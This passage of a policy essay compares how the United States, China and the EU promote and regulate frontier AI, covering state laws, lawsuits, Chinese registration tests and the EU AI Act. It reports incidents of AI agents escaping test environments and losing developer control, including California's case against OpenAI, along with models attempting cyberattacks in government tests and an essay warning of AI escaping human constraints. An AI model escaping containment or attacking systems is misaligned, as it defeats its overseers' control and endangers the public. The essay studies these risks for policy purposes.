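Laws on the use of AI are not converging in the same way. Colorado has narrowed its law, Minnesota has banned one type of tool, and California has its own rules on automated decisions. In June 2026, Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch* reported that Connecticut had passed new privacy and AI laws, and that a Midwestern jurisdiction was considering what could become the country's strictest rules on AI audits. This patchwork therefore mostly affects businesses that use AI, which are also more likely to respond to uncertainty by waiting.

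### Rules that companies cannot read

The federal review of frontier models creates a different kind of uncertainty, because the government has settled the rules but kept them private. Officials presented the framework at the White House in early August 2026 to a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites people familiar with the framework, who said it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either term. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests used to decide may be classified.

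Smaller companies complain that they don't know where the threshold lies or who will be on the list of "trusted partners" with early access to the most powerful models. Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, and companies that make them are unsure whether they could submit one voluntarily. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

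The exemption could also help these companies by sparing them review while they try to catch up. But it leaves out the open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that worry Washington most, so it does little for restraint.

The investment example gives a rough idea of what attending the briefing is worth. Suppose a race makes waiting impossible. A company that knows the rules will invest only if they are light, so its expected profit is ½ × 30 = 15. A company that has to invest without knowing them can expect 5. Knowing the rules is therefore worth 10, or a tenth of the project's cost, and secrecy gives that advantage to the companies that attended the briefing.

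Both opponents and supporters of stronger AI regulation have criticized the secrecy. Adam Thierer of R Street, who opposes heavy regulation, told Nolan that it would lead to "a behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than Biden's rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wants stronger rules, thinks a civilian agency should do the job and that people should be able to see and question its decisions. An ethics watchdog has sued the administration in federal court for information about the reviews, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

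### Rules made by lawsuit

When legislators don't act, courts may end up writing the rules. Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI* reports that the new chief judge of the federal court covering San Francisco asked at a legal conference in California whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave judges to work out how to regulate AI.

State attorneys general have already begun suing OpenAI. Florida brought what it called the first state lawsuit against the company, over harm from ChatGPT. On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate but coordinated suits. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, explains that these states accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. Their suits rely on ordinary laws against deceptive business practices, which every state has.

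California's case of 16 November goes further because it concerns how OpenAI develops models as well as what it sells. The state sued over the July attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models and then missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped the test environment. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

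California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which deals with activities that endanger a whole community. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem and that the lawsuit singles OpenAI out, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

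In its reply, OpenAI doesn't answer the claim that it misled people, but it does identify a weakness of making rules through orders against single companies. An order against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI, so Anthropic and Meta, which have disclosed break-ins by their own models, would have to guess whether the same standard applied to them.

The possible penalties are also hard to predict. California asks for $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If a court instead counted each of a hypothetical million customers who had seen a misleading safety claim, the total would be $5 billion. In 2022, a California appeals court did uphold a large total, about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, after the trial judge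 counted the company's misleading communications one by one.

That case took six years from the state's complaint to the appeal court's decision, long enough for developers to release many generations of models. But an early court order or settlement could come much sooner.

An uncertain legal standard can make companies too careful or not careful enough, as John Calfee and Richard Craswell showed in 1984. Some companies take extra precautions to be sure of meeting the standard, while others take fewer because they might escape punishment. Nobody can say in general which effect the threat of a lawsuit will have. Lawsuits have one clear advantage for a government that wants to both promote and regulate AI, because a developer that causes no harm and makes no false claims doesn't have to wait for permission.

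### One federal standard

Many people think a single federal law would serve both aims. Just after the Senate removed the moratorium, Jianli Yang argued that Washington has a duty both to promote AI and to regulate it. He thinks uniform standards would free companies from conflicting state rules and give customers at home and abroad a reason to trust American AI. Frontier developers and start-ups have both asked for one standard.

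Opponents argue that if Congress preempted state laws without setting a federal standard, companies would gain certainty only in the sense that they would have fewer rules. The attorneys general argued in November 2025 that states must be able to protect their residents, especially children, from AI's risks.

These positions are compatible, because they are about different bills. What matters is what a bill would provide in exchange for the laws it removes:

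| Proposal | State laws it would override | What it would put in their place |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | Nothing |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Those that courts strike down | A request for a federal law |
| House draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Audits, disclosure and incident reports |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models |

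The attorneys general are right about the first two. The June draft is harder to judge. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would require outside audits of the leading developers twice a year, which SB 53 does not. The draft would probably add restraint for frontier models. House Democrats still rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups objected to the freeze on state laws.

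The draft House bill's wording could also create new legal uncertainty. It would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A ban on nudification tools mainly regulates use, but a company could argue that it dictates how developers build their image models. Courts would have to decide where development ends, which could take most of the three years.

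Federal preemption might leave companies with less clarity. Preemption bills usually spare laws that apply to every business, as the 2025 moratorium largely did. Congress could therefore override California's SB 53, which tells developers what to publish and when, but leave in place the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which a court decides after the fact what a developer should have done. A federal standard would avoid this only if compliance gave companies some protection in court. That would be a valuable concession to the industry, and legislators could reasonably ask for strong duties in return.

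### The case for leaving some rules open

Some legal uncertainty may be worth accepting while AI changes quickly. The Stimson Center says decentralized regulation has helped make the United States agile and innovative, but it also warns of weak federal safety rules. States can try different laws and learn from each other, and they don't always choose the strictest. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill on frontier AI than SB 53, which he signed a year later.

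Vague wording can also be deliberate. Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, compared precise rules with broad standards in 1992. Legislators must decide what a rule, such as a speed limit, requires before people act, while a court decides afterwards what a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", requires. Rules are worth the early effort when the same situation comes up often. Standards suit rare or unforeseeable situations, which include many failures of frontier models. A standard is also harder to design around than an exact limit, such as those on exported chips.

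But this argument supports only some kinds of uncertainty. A developer can plan around a duty to take reasonable care if it knows that the duty will last and which agency or court will judge it. It learns nothing useful from a secret threshold, or from not knowing whether a state law will still be in force by summer. A government that waits to see how AI develops keeps its options open, as the company in the example does, but it also prolongs the uncertainty that makes others wait.

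Legislators can reduce legal uncertainty by deciding in advance when they will reconsider a rule. From January 2027, a California department has to review SB 53's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. Developers therefore know the current definitions and roughly when the department may recommend changing them.

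## How China and the European Union pursue both aims

China and the European Union have both tried to promote AI while imposing binding rules on the companies that build it. Their experience is useful evidence because the United States has no federal law on frontier models. Since 2023, China has required companies to test and register chatbots before offering them to the public, and its best models have stayed close to the American ones. The EU passed a comprehensive AI law in 2024, then in 2026 postponed a large part of it that had not yet taken effect.

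### How China promotes AI

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its plan for "AI Plus", a program to spread AI through industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan set loosely defined targets of more than 70% adoption for smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The program mainly promotes the use of AI, an area where the White House also thinks the United States is weak. Xin Guobin, a vice minister of industry, said in August 2026 that Chinese industry had largely integrated AI at every stage from research to maintenance, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). He gave no figure for how many companies use it.

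The state also invests directly through a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (more than $8 billion). Caixin reported in October that the fund had backed a first group of projects. It also reported that the government had finished placing 800 billion yuan of policy finance in areas that include AI, though only part of that money went to AI (both reports are linked in Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation*, 2026).

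Local governments subsidize computing power. Shenzhen, for example, offers up to 500 million yuan a year in vouchers, which cover up to half of what a company pays to train a model, or 60% for a start-up. Some poorer provinces have cut electricity bills for data centers that use Chinese chips. These cuts make up for the chips' lower efficiency, so they help both the AI and chip industries.

At the end of June 2026, China had 2.8 times as much AI computing capacity as a year earlier, according to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's economic planning agency. The agency cited an estimate that a national computing network would attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030. But its spokesman warned local governments not to rush in all at once, the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported. Such a rush would leave some provinces with data centers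 that nobody needs.

### What a Chinese company must do before a release

China regulates AI through a series of separate rules. The Cyberspace Administration, which also polices the internet, enforces most of them.

| Subject | In force since | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register algorithms that could influence public opinion |
| Deepfakes and similar media | January 2023 | Label content that could mislead people and verify users' identities |
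| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before opening to the public |
| AI-generated content | September 2025 | Add a visible label, and a hidden one in the file's data |

The security assessment is the nearest thing any major power has to a license for chatbots. A technical standard from February 2024 explains how a company should carry it out:

1. The company takes samples of its training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.
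2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks.
3. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, which must answer at least 90% acceptably.
4. It checks refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

The company then files the results with the regulator's local office, which can run its own tests before passing the application to Beijing. The limit on refusals helps promote the industry, because a chatbot that declined every sensitive question would lose customers even if it satisfied censors.

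China also narrowed the rules, partly to promote AI. The April 2023 draft would have required training data and answers to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could have guaranteed. The final version requires companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempts research and any model that a company does not offer to the Chinese public. A developer can therefore train a model and use it internally without registering it, so these rules would not have covered a test like the one OpenAI's agents broke out of in July 2026.

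Registration was slow at first. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August. Baidu spent some of that time waiting for the rules, and it probably also used the time to improve the product. The process then became routine. The regulator had registered 64 services by the end of 2023 and 302 a year later.

### Why enforcement tightens and loosens

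How strictly the state enforces these rules depends heavily on politics. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains how in *High Wire* (2024). China's top leaders set a direction, and the agencies below them try to show they are following it. While the leaders want growth, agencies hold back and problems accumulate. After a scandal or a crisis, the leaders change course, and several agencies then compete to look strict. They often go too far, because companies have little hope of beating them in court. This scares investors and slows growth, and the leaders signal to the agencies to ease off.

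Zhang developed this account from the campaign against China's internet companies. In November 2020 regulators halted a share sale by Ant Group, a payments company. They fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following April and the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan in July 2022. By then the economy was weak, and leaders were already promising to support the same industry. Abiri cites an earlier article in which Zhang argued that Beijing had also used the campaign to push these companies toward core technologies such as AI. If so, Beijing restrained their internet businesses partly to promote their work on those technologies.

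In a later article, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang finds the state lenient toward AI companies because it is their investor, customer and supplier as well as their regulator. She expects this leniency to help Chinese companies in the short run but warns that officials may let dangers build up until there is a serious accident, to which they would respond suddenly and harshly.

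China's courts have been fairly lenient so far. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion from the Supreme People's Court that requires victims of harm caused by generative AI to show that the provider was at fault. But according to official commentary on the opinion, developers of more autonomous systems owe a higher duty of care, so companies that build agents face more legal risk than those that build chatbots.

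The regulator has also enforced its rules in bursts. In a campaign against the misuse of AI that began in April 2025, it took action against more than 3,500 AI products within about two months. Unlike an American company, a Chinese one can expect the rules to remain in force, but these bursts make it hard to predict how strictly officials will apply them next year.

### What Beijing said in November 2026

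China does not yet have a national law devoted to AI, but on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said that it would speed up work on a basic and comprehensive one. Caixin reports that she also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life.

To help companies meet these duties, the government plans transition periods, official guidance and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision, according to ifeng's *China Fits Runaway AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026). In return, developers and operators would have to disclose risks, flaws and incidents. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 also mentions "trigger-based" regulation, which sounds like the triggers some Americans want. The brief reference does not specify what conditions would bring a restriction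 into force.

At the same news conference, the agency promised a fuller set of "AI Plus" policies with detailed plans for key industries, according to Sina's *NDRC to Improve the "AI Plus" Policy System* (2026). The agency that plans investment in AI thus also announced the law meant to limit AI. Biber's work on agencies with conflicting goals suggests that the agency will pay more attention to investment, though the Cyberspace Administration would probably remain the main enforcer.

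There is also reason to doubt that China will pass an AI law soon. The State Council included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. The NDRC had already promised faster work on a law in July 2026, when it said it wanted AI to develop quickly and steadily, according to TMTPost's *NDRC to Speed Up the AI Law* (2026).

A more striking warning followed on 16 November, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026) under the name Qing Yuan. The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie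 Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

In the essay, Qing Yuan calls for firm safety limits and human control of AI, but also for "reasonable" room for industry to experiment, and does not ask anyone to slow down. Qing Yuan criticizes export controls and the broad use of national security to justify them, and suggests that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. That would leave the most dangerous models for later. As jacquesthibs notes, the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

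But other officials have raised similar concerns. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for quickly building a complete system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe. The concern in the *Qiushi* essay is therefore unlikely to be isolated, even if no one has yet turned it into a rule.

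### Whether rules held China back

China's AI industry shows no clear sign of serious damage from compulsory checks before release. Its companies have worked under such checks since August 2023, and over roughly that period they have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. DeepSeek and Moonshot became internationally known while the rules were in force. According to a study by MIT and Hugging Face cited by ifeng, Chinese open models accounted for 17.1% of worldwide downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8% for American ones.

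This is good evidence against the claim that any compulsory test makes a country lose the AI race. It is weaker evidence about how much such tests slow developers, since the gap might have been five months without them. A shortage of chips has probably held Chinese developers back more than paperwork has, and subsidies may have offset some of the burden. The rules apply when a company opens a service to the public, so its engineers can train the next model while officials examine the last one, and the delays do not add up from one model to the next.

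Critics object that these are censorship rules and have little to do with safety. The standard's list of 31 risks largely supports them. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. Nine concern discrimination, seven the rights of individuals, five commercial misconduct, and two unreliable answers in sensitive fields. None is specifically about helping someone build a biological weapon, or about a model that escapes its developer's control. The standard mentions such dangers only as longer-term matters that deserve attention.

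This objection matters less for speed than it seems to. Whether a test looks for political dissent or hacking skills, a company has to write questions, hire people to judge the answers and wait for an official. But a developer can often satisfy a censor by adding filters to a finished model, while making a model safe may require changes during training or a decision not to publish its weights. China's experience provides little evidence of how much of a burden those measures would be.

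On safety, the objection is decisive. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American tests. Zhou Li (周力) reports in *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026) that Moonshot has made the model's full weights public, as two other leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, have done with their best models. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on one test of reasoning about software flaws, above Anthropic's Mythos 5, which American officials had temporarily banned. Chinese developers answer that security teams can inspect open models and use them for defense. That is true, but attackers can use them too, and the registration system did not prevent these releases.

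China relies mostly on voluntary measures to address the most dangerous AI capabilities. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of safety commitments through an industry alliance. A government-backed framework from the same year, revised in 2025, discusses loss of control and weapons but is not binding. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the American and British testing institutes, has no authority to block a model's release. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees the association as evidence that ideas about AI safety can spread between very different political systems.

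### Whether China restrains itself

China's generative AI rules took effect 11 weeks before Biden signed his executive order on AI, and they went further in one respect. China made developers pass an assessment before they could serve the public, whereas Biden required only reports. Americans who oppose AI rules nonetheless often doubt that China would accept similar ones, as David Sacks did over Biden's order.

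The record so far mostly supports a narrower version of the claim, that China will not slow development of its most capable models for the sake of safety. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training. It adds that the United States currently has no incentive to accept international limits either.

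China restrains what threatens the party's control and, for now, promotes most of the rest. That could change if its leaders came to see runaway AI as a threat to their own control, and the *Qiushi* essay gives them a reason to. China already has a regulator, a registration system and companies used to tests, so it could add a test for dangerous capabilities much faster than if it were starting from nothing. In terms of the earlier race models, the essay is weak evidence that Beijing would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. A rule that delayed a powerful Chinese model on safety grounds would be much stronger evidence.

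### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the EU's law as a response to AI's risks that also positions Europe "to play a leading role globally". The Act became law in 2024. It sorts AI systems by how they could hurt people:

- **Prohibited uses.** These include social scoring, manipulation that causes serious harm, and guessing employees' emotions at work. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.
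- **High-risk systems.** Some make or inform important decisions, such as whom to hire, lend to or admit to a school. Others are safety components in products such as medical devices. Their makers must manage risks, check data quality, keep records and allow for human oversight.
- **Systems that could deceive.** A chatbot has to make clear that it is a machine, and developers must mark AI-generated content.
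- **Everything else.** Most AI, such as spam filters, falls here and has no new duties.

These tiers depend on how someone uses AI, which does not work well for a model with many different uses. Legislators therefore added separate rules for general-purpose models. Every developer of such a model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Most must also give technical documentation to regulators and to companies that build on the model, though many open models are exempt from this requirement.

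Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model's weights. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code of practice for these duties, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security and Meta refused to sign.

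The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Mills (2026) confirms in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that the later amendments did not change this date. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and can restrict a model's availability on the European market or recall it. The United States has no equivalent law.

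### How the EU promotes AI

In its AI Continent Action Plan, published in April 2025, the Commission committed itself to making Europe "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence". Abiri quotes this phrase as an example of how the language of competition has spread beyond Washington and Beijing. The plan's main measures concern computing power. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-center capacity within five to seven years and support up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. It set aside a €20 billion fund for the gigafactories, as part of a drive to raise €200 billion in public and private investment.

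The largest American technology companies spent more than ten times the fund's size on capital projects in 2025 alone. Zhou adds that Europe imports 60% of its AI chips from the American company Nvidia, so much of the money will go to the American industry that Europe hopes to catch up with.

The plan also promised help for companies that must follow the AI Act, including a service desk to answer their questions. Such help could promote AI without weakening any rule, because a small company that gets a clear answer spends less on lawyers. But advisers can explain only what officials have already decided, and by 2026 the EU still lacked most of the technical standards supporting its rules for high-risk AI.

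### A correction or a retreat

In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They took effect on 27 July, as the Slovenian news site Siol reported in *Nova pravila za umetno inteligenco* ("New rules for artificial intelligence"). The amendments gave companies 16 more months before the duties for high-risk AI systems apply. Companies had expected those duties to start within a week of 27 July.

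| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI content by generators already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each country | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
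| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | None | December 2026 |

The missing standards are the best evidence that delaying the high-risk duties was a correction. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the Act. The European Parliament's research service reports in *AI Act* (2026) that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. If the high-risk duties had applied in August 2026, companies would have had to interpret the law's general phrases themselves and risk large fines if they were wrong.

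The EU also kept most of the law, including its main provisions and risk-based approach, according to Parliament's press release *EP approves simplification measures and "nudifier" app ban* (2026). The new prohibition covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps. It followed a scandal in which xAI's chatbot Grok produced huge numbers of sexualized images of real people. Adding the prohibition suggests that legislators did not simply want fewer rules.

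Other evidence suggests that competition mattered too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no "stop the clock" and no grace period, but four months later the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules. In February 2025 it had already dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier for victims to sue over harm from AI. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that supporters described the Omnibus in terms of simplification and "protecting Europe's competitiveness".

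Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so while others fear that the changes weaken it too much, she thinks they don't go far enough. She calls them "more cosmetic than real" because the EU mostly delayed the requirements instead of easing them. That is a little too harsh, since ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that smaller organizations also get simpler obligations. But she is right that a delay fixes a badly designed rule only if someone uses the time to redesign it.

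The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI but kept those for general-purpose models on schedule, although the companies' letter had asked for relief from both. The high-risk rules fall on European banks, employers and manufacturers. The general-purpose rules fall mainly on American and Chinese developers, because Europe has few of its own. The lack of standards for the high-risk rules explains this pattern about as well as self-interest does, since developers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice to follow. Either way, Europe has not yet shown that it will enforce costly rules against an industry it is trying to build.

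The Omnibus looks like a justified correction of the timetable, and competitive pressure made it much easier to agree on. The next deadline will be a better test. The Commission first proposed starting the high-risk duties once standards were ready, with the later dates as a limit. Legislators chose fixed dates, which companies can plan around more easily. But if the standards are still missing in late 2027, the EU will have to enforce unclear rules or postpone them again. A second delay would give companies a reason to put off preparing, as Colorado's changes did for employers there.

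### The three governments compared

None of the three governments has both strongly promoted and strongly restrained the same frontier developers. The United States has the strongest developers and restrains them mostly by agreement. China's binding rules for its developers mainly cover speech, and the EU has strict rules for frontier models but builds few of them.

They also differ in what changes over time. Emmie Hine, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, finds China more consistent than the United States because it has steadily aimed to balance economic development and social stability. That is true of China's written rules, but Zhang's account shows how much can change while those rules stay the same.

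| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Fewer rules, faster permits, public land, federal purchasing, export support | "AI Plus", state funds, computing vouchers, cheap electricity | Funds for gigafactories, more data centers, help with compliance |
| Binding rules | Chip export controls and state laws, but no federal law on frontier models | Registration, security assessment and labels for public services | Bans and duties for general-purpose models, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |
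| Voluntary rules | Testing by CAISI, federal review before release, the accord of September 2026 | Safety commitments by companies, a national safety framework | Code of practice for general-purpose models |
| Stability | Low: presidents cancel each other's orders, and chip policy has reversed repeatedly | High for the written rules, low for enforcement | High for the structure of the law, low for its deadlines |
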